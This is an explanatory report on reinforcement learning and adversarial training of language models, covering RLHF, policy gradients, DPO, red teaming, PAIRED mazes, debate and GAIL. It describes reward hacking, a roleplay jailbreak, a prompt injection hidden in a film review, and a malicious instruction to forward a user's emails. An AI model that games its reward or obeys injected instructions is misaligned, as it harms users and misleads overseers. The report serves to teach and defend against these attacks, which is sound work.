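# Adversarial and conflict-based reinforcement learning: what the terms mean and how they differ from standard training

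## How reinforcement learning trains a neural network's policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, and AI companies now use it to turn language models into assistants. In adversarial reinforcement learning, a second optimising process, the adversary, selects training situations to make the program fail. The adversarial versions keep most of the ordinary method, so they are hard to understand without knowing it.

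### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that learns to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the situation the thermostat faces, here the current temperature. The action is what it does next, which is to turn the heater on or off. After each action it receives a reward, a number that is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. After many attempts, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and leave it off when the room is warm, because that brings more reward.

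A thermostat's policy would fit in a small table, but a table for chess or conversation would be impossibly large, so a neural network is used instead. The network takes a description of the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. Its weights (adjustable internal numbers) determine which probabilities it outputs for a given state, and training the policy means changing these weights.

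Many tasks consist of episodes. An episode is one complete run, such as a game of chess, after which the task resets to a starting state. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Training uses only the return, so the designer must choose rewards that reflect the intended goal. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program that also earned reward for taking pieces might find ways to take them but still lose the game.

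The standard objective is to make the expected reward as large as possible. For the simplest case, with one state and one action per episode, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives it in a form that comes to this:

J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ], with s ∼ P(s) and a ∼ π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π for the policy they produce, R for the reward and E for an average. P(s) is the distribution of situations, or how often each one occurs. In longer episodes, P covers only the starting state. Later states depend on the policy's actions and the environment's responses, and the return replaces the single reward.

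Ordinary training fixes P(s) in advance, or at least does not choose it to target the policy's weaknesses. Because J is an average, it weights each situation by its frequency. For example, a policy that earns 1 in 999 of 1,000 equally common situations and 0 in the other has an expected reward of 0.999. A worst-case objective, which scores a policy by the situation where it does worst, would give it 0.

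### The policy-gradient update

Nobody can compute that average exactly, since it runs over every state and every action. Policy-gradient methods estimate from samples which way to move the weights. The program runs its current policy, records what it did and what return followed, and then adjusts the weights a little:

θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights so that action a becomes more probable in state s. G is the return that followed the action, b is a baseline (roughly, the return one would have expected anyway) and α is a small step size. The action becomes more probable when G is above b and less probable when G is below it. The difference, G − b, is called the advantage. This algorithm is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The methods in use today are mostly refinements of it.

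Suppose all returns in a task lie between 8 and 10. Without a baseline, every update raises the probability of the sampled action, even a poor one, and learning depends on good actions getting slightly larger increases. Subtracting a baseline of 9 makes the updates lower the probability of poor actions. Sutton and Barto prove that a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, provided it does not depend on the action. It can also greatly reduce the noise. In their test on a small corridor maze, REINFORCE learned much faster with a baseline than without one.

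A common way to get a baseline for language models is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. Suppose two of four responses earn 1 and the other two earn 0. In the leave-one-out version that Lambert describes, the baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other three. A successful response then has an advantage of 1 − 1/3, or +2/3, and a failed one has 0 − 2/3, or −2/3. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero, so the model learns from a prompt only when some of its responses succeed and others fail.

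Two other algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the direction indicated by the advantage, the update stops pushing it further. PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the return and is typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. As *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) explains, it computes the baseline from the statistics of a group of responses, much as in the example of the four responses. Omitting the value model saves memory, which is one reason GRPO has become popular for training models to reason.

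### Language models as policies

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Researchers treat the model as a policy by taking the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The probability of the action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

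Lambert lists several ways this differs from the textbook setting. The prompts come from a dataset, and the response to one prompt does not affect which prompt comes next. A prompt and its response form a complete episode, although researchers can also model a longer conversation as an episode of many steps. The policy usually receives one reward for the whole response. It also starts from a model that has already learned to predict text from the web, whereas a textbook learner starts from random weights.

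Pretraining, that first stage of prediction, does not produce an assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar facts, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers normally combine several methods to produce that change.

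Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate those responses by making each of their tokens more probable. The model doesn't generate its own responses or receive a reward during this training, so it gets no direct signal about which responses to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies such a signal. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm updates the language model's weights. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way and used the same methods, with slight changes, for ChatGPT. InstructGPT's training was small by present standards.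 Lambert puts it at about 10,000 examples for the supervised stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. By 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training.

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy under enough optimisation pressure will find responses that score well and read badly. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. The usual brake is a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

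objective = expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities for its own responses rise further above the reference model's. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to where it began and the less freely it can change to increase reward. The penalty is common in RLHF but far from universal. *Gradient Regularization* notes that the teams behind the recent GLM-4.5 and Olmo models left it out.

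Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with a math problem's known solution or by running tests on code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of this check as the reward. Tülu 3's training ended with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts, after roughly a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs. Lambert reports that people training with RLVR often turn off the KL penalty.

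Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) keeps the human comparisons but drops the reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as training the model directly on preference pairs with a binary cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. For each pair, the update makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. There is no reward model, and in the basic version the policy generates no responses during training, so it learns only from pairs collected beforehand. DPO needs less computation and is more stable than RLHF. Lambert nonetheless finds that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better in practice, but concedes that their advantage is hard to quantify.

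### Attacks and how researchers count them

Any of these methods can train a model to refuse certain requests, and much adversarial training concerns whether the model keeps refusing them. For example, a cinema might train its chatbot never to reveal how a film ends.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a chatbot politely refuses to tell a customer a story's ending, but reveals it when the customer asks for a short play in which a forgetful usher describes the last scene to a colleague.

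In a prompt injection, the text that reaches the model contains instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user, and the model follows them. Suppose the customer asks the chatbot to summarise a film review from the web, and someone has hidden an instruction in the review for any AI that reads it to reply with a poem about cheese. The chatbot replies with the poem, even though the customer did nothing wrong, because the attack was in the review.

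Red teaming means deliberately searching for such failures, usually on behalf of the people responsible for the model. For example, the cinema's staff might try to get the chatbot to reveal film endings and keep a list of the wordings that work.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of test cases, in which the model fails as the attacker intended. The choice of unit can change the rate considerably. If the staff try five wordings on each of ten films and twelve of the fifty attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 24%. If those twelve successes are spread across eight films, the rate per film is 80%.

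A judge, which is a program or model, also has to score each exchange and decide whether it counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a very simple attack, sending the same request several times unchanged. The attack's success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers. An informal review by hand gave an estimate of 42%. Checking only for refusal phrases can overstate success because a response can contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker.

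Even a better judge may distort comparisons, because its errors may differ from one system to another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which one judge puts the success rate at 60% on average against one system, which is too high, and at 46% against another, which is too low, so part of the gap comes from the judge. The paper also criticizes studies for seldom stating their criteria for success, which leaves nothing to check a judge's accuracy against. A judge's errors matter more when it supplies the reward in training, because the policy then learns from them.

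### Which situations the update shapes

The policy-gradient formula contains a state s, and Sutton and Barto show that the exact gradient is a sum over states, each weighted by how often the policy visits it. A state that never occurs in training therefore contributes nothing. If a prompt is missing from a language model's training dataset, the model writes no response to it, receives no reward, and gets no update from it. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO have the same limit because they learn from a fixed collection of examples.

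A small case from the same book makes the point with an opponent. A program that learns tic-tac-toe by playing one imperfect player many times can arrive at the best possible way of beating that player. Nothing in the procedure prepares it for a different one. (Self-play, in which the opponent is a version of the learner, is one response to this.)

Networks do generalise, however. All states share the same weights, so an update made for one state changes behaviour in others, and this can improve play or performance even in many states the network has never seen. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and a program can experience only a tiny fraction of them. Gerald Tesauro's network still learned to play it better than any earlier program, and eventually better than the best human players, by applying what it had learned from similar positions to new ones. Lambert likewise reports that RLHF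 generalises across domains far better than supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

How far the effects of training spread depends on what the network treats as similar, which nobody can determine from the training data. Tülu 3's developers, for example, could run reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone while the model kept its abilities across a broad range of other tasks. Lambert counts this as a strength of the method, and it is one for preserving abilities. But if training on one kind of prompt can leave behaviour on other kinds largely unchanged, it may also fail to correct faults in that behaviour.

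The cinema's chatbot has the same problem. Training it to refuse plain questions about endings will probably also cover rewordings of those questions. It may or may not cover the forgetful usher request, which looks more like the creative writing the chatbot has learned to help with. Training shapes a policy in the situations it samples and in those the network handles similarly, but the policy's behaviour in other situations has never been scored with a reward.

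## What adversarial or conflict-based training means

Adversarial training searches for situations in which a policy fails and trains the policy on them.

In this report, training is adversarial when another optimising process, the adversary, chooses part of what the learner encounters and is rewarded at least partly for the learner's failures. The adversary may be a second neural network, a numerical search for changes to a camera image that cause errors, or a group of people looking for prompts that make a chatbot fail.

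In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues train simulated robots to walk, hop or balance while a second network, the adversary, pushes them. With a one-legged hopper, the adversary applies its force to the foot. Whenever the hopper receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. The adversary has no task of its own, so it can score well only by making the hopper do badly.

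Random variation does not meet the definition. Robotics researchers often pick friction levels or obstacle positions at random during training, a method known as domain randomisation, but nothing directs these changes at the learner's weaknesses. A teaching program that sets hard exercises and earns reward when the learner improves does not meet the definition either.

### The max–min objective

The general form of adversarial training is:

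max_π min_{a∈A} J(π, a)

Here π is the learner's policy, and A is the set of choices the adversary is allowed. The letter a stands for one of those choices, such as a pattern of pushes, a maze layout or a prompt, whereas in the policy-gradient update it stands for the learner's action. J(π, a) is the expected return of π when the adversary chooses a. For a given policy, the inner minimum is the return under the most damaging choice in A. The outer maximum selects the policy for which this worst-case return is highest. If the adversary is a trained network, a stands for that network's whole policy.

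Suppose a walking robot can learn one of two gaits. The fast gait earns a reward of 10 in calm air and 2 in wind, and the careful gait earns 7 in calm air and 6 in wind. If one episode in ten is windy, the fast gait averages 9.2 and the careful gait 6.9, so ordinary training favours the fast one. An adversary that controls the wind would make every episode windy, so the fast gait would earn 2 and the careful gait 6, and the max–min objective therefore favours the careful one.

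Some papers write the formula the other way round, with the same meaning. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), J is a cost, so the learner minimises it and the adversary maximises it.

The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on the set A. Pinto and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning is equivalent to training against an adversary of zero strength. At the other extreme, an adversary with unlimited force can always stop the robot from doing its task, so the robot has nothing to learn from. Between these extremes, the stronger the adversary, the more the training concentrates on the learner's worst outcomes instead of its average ones.

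In the formula, the learner commits to a policy and the adversary then responds. In the zero-sum game that Pinto and colleagues study, this order doesn't affect the best achievable value. A pair of policies that reaches this value is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe computing an exact equilibrium as generally intractable in complex games.

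Pinto and colleagues therefore approximate the solution by training the robot for a while with the adversary's weights frozen, then training the adversary with the robot's weights frozen, and repeating. This alternation may never converge, so the training may not reach the goal the formula describes.

### Four questions that separate the regimes

Many different methods fit this definition, and four questions are enough to tell them apart.

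Adversarial methods differ in what the adversary controls. Schott and colleagues distinguish changes to a policy's observations from changes to the environment's dynamics. Altering a robot's camera image has an effect only if it changes how the policy acts, whereas a shove moves the robot whatever the policy does. An adversary can also set the task before an episode begins, play the other side of a game, or write the prompt.

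Researchers can train the adversary in parallel with the learner, so that it adapts during training, or use one they trained beforehand, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). Pinto and colleagues chose parallel training because a learner can overfit to a fixed adversary. It would learn to withstand that adversary's pushes but might still fall over when pushed differently.

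A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of strategies. If an attacker language model also earns a bonus for writing varied prompts, it can gain without the defender losing anything, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the max–min formula describes it only roughly.

These methods differ in which model developers keep after training. Pinto and colleagues train an adversary only to make a walking policy more robust. In self-play, one policy can play both sides of the game. When developers train an attacker and a defender language model together, they normally keep the defender, though the attacker may be useful for testing other models.

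The table applies these questions to four common regimes. Red-team-driven fine-tuning trains a model to withstand attacks that people or other models have already found, while joint attacker–defender training updates the attacker and the defender during one run.

| Regime | What the adversary controls | Does it adapt during training? | Zero-sum? | Model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case perturbation | Observations or physical forces | Often | Usually | The learner |
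| Self-play | The opponent's moves | Yes, as the policy improves | Yes in two-player win-or-lose games | The shared policy |
| Red-team-driven fine-tuning | Prompts | Not within a single round | Usually no explicit game | The target model |
| Joint attacker–defender training | Prompts | Yes | Depends on the rewards | Usually the defender |

### "Conflict-based training" is not an established method

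The phrase "conflict-based training" has no fixed technical meaning in machine learning. A search of preprints for the exact phrase finds only two papers, both about training people. *Rehearsal* (2023) presents a system that simulates arguments so that users can practise conflict resolution. *InCoRe* (2025) gives trainee teachers practice with a simulated student in difficult classroom situations.

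"Conflict" appears in the names of several machine-learning projects, but with unrelated meanings. In *CASA*, a paper on reinforcement learning algorithms, the conflict is between two steps of one learner's procedure, estimating how good its policy is and improving that policy. In Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, "conflict" refers to the subject matter of a military simulator, in which a learning program learned to navigate to a waypoint.

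The most likely source of confusion is conflict-based search, an algorithm for planning routes. *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with two mice, each heading for its own piece of cheese. Each mouse has a three-step route, and the conflict is that both routes pass through the same square at the same moment.

The algorithm first plans a route for each mouse, ignoring the other. When it detects the collision, it splits the problem into two branches, each of which forbids a different mouse from entering the shared square at that moment. It replans the affected route in each branch and continues with the plan that has the fewest total steps until it finds one without collisions. In the example, one mouse waits for a step, which raises the total from six steps to seven.

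This procedure is not adversarial. Sharon and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate fully, and the basic algorithm trains no network. In *Learning to Resolve Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search*, Huang, Dilkina and Koenig (2020) added learning by training a ranking function to pick which collision to resolve first. The function learned by imitating a slower procedure that makes good choices. This is conflict-based search with training, but it is still not adversarial because no part of it earns reward when the learner fails.

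"Conflict-based training" for an AI system is best taken as a loose name for adversarial training. The phrase doesn't specify which training regime the speaker means.

### Two meanings of "adversarial reinforcement learning"

"Adversarial reinforcement learning" is an established term with two uses. In one, researchers train a policy against an adversary to make the policy robust. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term as a heading for such work, including that of Pinto and colleagues.

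In the other use, reinforcement learning trains the attacker while the target stays unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a journal club's post, summarises a well-known case by Adam Gleave and colleagues. The targets were policies that earlier researchers had trained by self-play, for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, to compete in simulated two-player contests such as sumo wrestling. Gleave's team froze a target's weights and trained an opponent that reliably beat it, using about 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the target's own training.

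Freezing the target gives the attacker an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the target is now part of the environment and responds according to fixed rules. The target does not learn from losing, so the experiment is an attack on it, not adversarial training. The experiment becomes adversarial training if the researchers then update the target on games against the attacker.

Such an attack also puts a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed policy. If a trained attacker wins 80% of its games, the best opponent must win at least 80%. A low win rate is much weaker evidence that the policy is hard to exploit, because a better search might have found a stronger attacker.

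### Levels built to defeat the learner

Some adversaries design the whole task. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a learner to navigate mazes while an adversary placed the starting point, the goal and the walls. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's return, its best move is to wall off the goal. Every attempt then fails and earns the same return, so the learner learns nothing.

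The max–min formula has the same weakness. If A contains even one impossible maze, every policy's worst result is complete failure, so a skilled policy scores no higher than a useless one.

The method that Dennis and colleagues propose, called PAIRED, adds a third network, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the learner. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = return of the antagonist − return of the learner

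In an impossible maze, the antagonist and the learner both fail, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing. It scores well only with a maze that the antagonist can solve and the learner cannot. Because faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze of this kind. As the learner masters easier mazes, the adversary must produce harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on human-designed mazes that none had encountered in training. Each method had 50 trials per maze, ten for each of five training runs.

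| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary rewarded only for the learner's low return | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

A second experiment used a simulated hopper and an adversary that twisted its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the limit on the adversary's strength from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to all of it, then removed the limit. The adversary rewarded only for low returns then drove the hopper's reward to zero, where it stayed. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable without such a limit. These are small simulated tasks, and 18% is a low success rate, but the results show that what an adversary is rewarded for can matter as much as its strength.

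PAIRED counts as adversarial training because its adversary chooses the mazes and gains when the learner does worse than the antagonist. The adversary also needs the antagonist to do well, which the words "at least partly" in the definition allow. Whether the game is zero-sum depends on how its three networks are counted as players. The adversary and the antagonist both maximise the regret that the learner minimises, so if they count as one player, the game is zero-sum and the general formula applies with J equal to minus the regret.

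Dennis and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, where the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They also show that if success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds in every maze where success is possible, then minimising worst-case regret will select such a policy, while the plain max–min objective may not. The proof assumes that training has reached the equilibrium, and they acknowledge that training several networks together does not always converge.

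### Debate between models

In debate, the learner's opponent is another copy of the same model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents by self-play to argue about a question. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The aim is to let people supervise answers that are too complicated for them to check unaided.

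The game is zero-sum. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalises it with a verifier that either accepts or rejects a claim. The first debater's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second debater's is the probability that it rejects. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one debater can gain only what the other loses. (Subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero and changes nothing about how to play.)

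Training by debate is therefore adversarial. Each debater adds to the transcript the other must answer, and each gains when the other loses. Unlike in the robot and maze examples, the developers' goal is a model that gives correct answers, and withstanding attacks is only a means to that goal.

Competition produces correct answers only if honesty is the winning strategy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identifies the central assumption, which is that telling the truth is easier for the agent than lying. If this holds, an opponent can expose false statements, and training moves both debaters towards true ones. The paper also raises the questions of whether the assumption holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

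Debate has some theoretical support. Irving and colleagues show that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Without debaters, the judge could settle only questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies the evidence. Computer scientists believe NP is a much smaller class. *Doubly-Efficient Debate* addresses the objection that real models do not play perfectly. It describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

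In a simple first experiment, a classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the agents could not misreport a pixel's colour, so the result does not show how debate works when the debaters can make false statements.

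Debate is training only when it changes a model's weights. Researchers also have finished models argue with each other to improve an answer or a translation, which leaves the weights as they were. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) draws this distinction. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge. The paper uses debate to train the stronger model, and a weaker language model with frozen weights provides the rewards. The weaker model is a judge and not an adversary, because it gets no reward when a debater fails.

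### Adversarial imitation learning

A method can have "adversarial" in its name and still fall outside the definition. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that has recordings of an expert at work but receives no reward from the task. Their method, GAIL, trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator looks at a pair x, consisting of a state and the action taken in it, and estimates the probability D(x) that the pair came from the learner. The two networks compete over one expression:

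E_learner[ log D(x) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(x)) ] − λ · H(π)

Updates to the discriminator raise this value, and updates to the policy lower it. H measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to lower log D(x). If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a pair came from the learner, log D(x) is about −0.1. If it assigns only 10%, log D(x) is about −2.3, which is better for the policy. The policy therefore moves towards behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's.

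Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine control tasks. On the more complex simulated robots, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even from few recordings. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while ordinary supervised imitation never got above 60%. Supervised imitation needed less data on one task, reaching with an arm.

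The discriminator competes with the policy and supplies its reward, but the environment and the policy's own actions determine which states the policy encounters. The discriminator cannot produce a gust of wind or an awkward maze. If the expert walked only on level ground, the policy succeeds by walking like the expert there, and the training includes no search for ground on which it would fall.

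Adversarial training is treated separately from ordinary training because it changes which situations the policy learns from. By that standard, GAIL is imitation learning with a competitively trained reward. A broader definition that included GAIL would also be consistent, since a reward is arguably part of what the learner meets. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes GAIL as a max–min problem in which the opponent chooses a cost function, which looks much like the general formula. But the broader definition would group methods that search for a policy's weak points with methods that do not.

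### Conflicting instructions, penalties and hostile wording

A prompt can contain a conflict without involving an adversary. Suppose the cinema's developers write a thousand prompts in which their instructions forbid revealing a film's ending and the customer demands it. Training a chatbot on this fixed list is ordinary reinforcement learning, since nobody chose the prompts for their ability to make the model fail. The training becomes adversarial if the staff search for wordings that get the chatbot to reveal the ending and the developers train on those. An attack also doesn't have to contain an open contradiction. For example, the request for a play about a forgetful usher is polite and coherent, but a search for failures could easily produce it.

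Harsh penalties do not make training adversarial either. Lowering every reward by 10 also lowers a baseline computed from those rewards by 10, so the advantages and updates stay the same. A heavier penalty for one kind of failure does change the updates, and the policy will give up more of its other rewards to avoid that failure. But the prompts remain the same. A chatbot that loses 100 points for revealing an ending gets the same customers as one that loses a single point. In Pinto and colleagues' terms, this is still training against an adversary of zero strength.

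The same reasoning applies to prompts full of insults or threats. Training on them may teach a model to respond calmly to angry customers, but a prompt can be rude without having been chosen to make the model fail.

### Red teaming used only for evaluation

Red teaming involves an adversary, but it is part of training only if the results are used to update the model. Schott and colleagues note that a model's owner may use attacks to assess its weaknesses as well as to improve it. If the cinema's staff only record twelve successful wordings in a report, they have carried out an adversarial evaluation. The chatbot's weights are unchanged, so it will fail on those wordings again. If the developers then fine-tune the chatbot on the twelve wordings, that step is adversarial training, even though the search for attacks ended before it began.

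## How it differs from standard reinforcement learning

Adversarial training changes the situations a policy learns from but keeps the network, the update rule and often the optimiser. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained some simulated robots without disturbances, some with randomly varied physics, and some against learned adversaries that added their own actions to the robot's. They used PPO to update the policy in every case. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) also used standard PPO to train two teams that played hide-and-seek against each other.

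The table compares adversarial training with four kinds of training that have no opponent.

| Kind of training | Who chooses the situations | Does their distribution move? | Objective | What convergence means | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed environment | The environment's rules, together with the policy's own actions | Only because the policy's behaviour changes | Average return | More training no longer raises the return | Return in the same environment |
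| RLHF on fixed prompts | Random draws from a dataset | No | Average reward-model score, often with a KL penalty | More training no longer raises the score | Preferences of people or models on new prompts |
| Domain randomisation | Random draws from ranges that a designer sets | No, in the basic version | Average return over those ranges | More training no longer raises the average | Return under new physical conditions |
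| Hard-example selection | A rule that uses the policy's current success rates | Yes, within a fixed pool | Usually still the average reward | Accuracy stops rising | Accuracy on new problems at equal computing cost |
| Adversarial training | A process that gains when the learner fails | Yes, if the adversary adapts | Worst-case return, at least approximately | Neither side can gain by changing alone | Return against new attacks and on ordinary cases |

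### Following or ignoring an instruction

Suppose an assistant reads documents for its user, and each document contains one instruction. A benign instruction is part of the user's task, such as a note in a travel plan asking the assistant to add the dates to a calendar. A malicious one is a prompt injection, such as a line telling the assistant to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for following a benign instruction, −10 for following a malicious one, and 0 for ignoring either.

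If q is the share of documents with a malicious instruction, a model that always follows earns on average:

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−10) = 1 − 11q

When one document in a hundred is malicious, following everything earns an average reward of 0.89. Ignoring everything earns 0, so the model learns to follow. The two policies earn the same reward when the malicious share, q, is 1/11, or about 9%. Above that share, the model learns to ignore.

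The gradient shows how strongly. Assume for now that the model cannot tell the two kinds of instruction apart, so it follows both with the same probability p. The network sets p through a logit z, a number that can take any value, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is p(1 − 11q), and its gradient with respect to the logit is:

p(1 − p)(1 − 11q)

At p = 0.5, the gradient is +0.2225 for q = 0.01 and −1.125 for q = 0.5. With a step size of 1, one update would raise the probability of following from 50% to about 56% in the first case and lower it to about 25% in the second. The two cases use the same network, rewards and update formula, and differ only in the mix of documents.

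Raising the penalty for following a malicious instruction to 100 would also reverse the gradient, because always following would yield −0.01 even at q = 0.01. But as with the cinema's chatbot, a heavier penalty does not change the mix of documents.

In ordinary RLHF, the dataset determines q. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that 45.6% of customers' prompts were for text generation and 2.6% were for answering questions from a supplied text. Random sampling from such a collection would draw the first kind about 17 times as often as the second. Likewise, if 1% of the assistant's documents are malicious, they stay at 1% throughout training, however badly the model handles them.

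In longer episodes, the situations a policy encounters change as it improves. A chess program will reach endgames it never saw early in training, but nothing in standard training directs it towards the positions it plays worst.

### Random variation without an opponent

Domain randomisation varies the training conditions but still optimises average reward. In the example, a designer who doesn't know the true share of malicious documents, q, might draw it at random between 0 and 10% for each batch. Because the expected reward is linear in q, the average update is the same as if q were always 5%. Always following then earns 0.45, so the model learns to follow. A worst-case objective over the same range would use q = 10%, where following earns −0.1, and would favour ignoring.

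The same range can therefore lead to opposite policies. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that domain randomisation typically maximises the average return, which can be unacceptable when a policy must be safe in conditions that carry little weight in the average.

In practice, randomising a robot's physics during training can work better than using an adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues compared training with friction and mass drawn at random at the start of each run to training against a single adversary that interfered at every step. When they tested a one-legged hopper over the range of physics used for the randomisation, the randomised policy earned an average reward of 2,662, compared with 1,182 for plain PPO and 1,094 for the policy trained against the adversary. On separate tests with unusual combinations of friction, training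 against the adversary raised the reward from 472 to 913, but randomisation reached 1,636.

Randomisation failed on another robot, the half-cheetah, where the randomised policy scored 3,864 over its own training range, against 5,659 for plain PPO. The policy had become much better at low friction and worse elsewhere, and a different friction range removed the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the averaging objective, which lets a policy trade performance in one condition for performance in another. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the randomised policy did worse on the average it was meant to maximise, and they accept that optimisation difficulties were partly to blame. Training against several adversaries at once avoided this failure.

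Sources also differ on where the boundary between the two methods lies. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) counts adversarial disturbances as one form of domain randomisation, alongside static randomisation, where the ranges never change, and adaptive randomisation, where training updates them. Under the definition used here, adaptive randomisation is adversarial only if the updates favour conditions because the learner fails in them.

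### Selecting hard examples

Hard-example selection responds to the learner. In *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics questions and defined a question's difficulty as the share of the current model's attempts that fail. Having the model attempt every question would take a lot of compute, so it attempts only 256, and a second model estimates the difficulty of the rest from their similarity to these. Training then favours questions with a difficulty near 0.5.

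The reason is mathematical. If a model answers a question correctly with probability s and gives G independent responses, Sun and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the expected squared size of the gradient is proportional to:

s(1 − s)(1 − 1/G)

This is largest at s = 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The follow-or-ignore gradient has a similar factor, p(1 − p). Suppose the assistant follows the instruction in a malicious document 99% of the time. If it writes eight responses, there is a 92% chance that all eight follow the instruction. They then earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the document it handles worst. An adversary rewarded only for failures would favour this document, while a rule that selects for success rates near 50% would skip it.

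Sun and colleagues cut the time needed to match ordinary GRPO by 23% to 62% across six combinations of model and dataset, partly by reusing recent responses.

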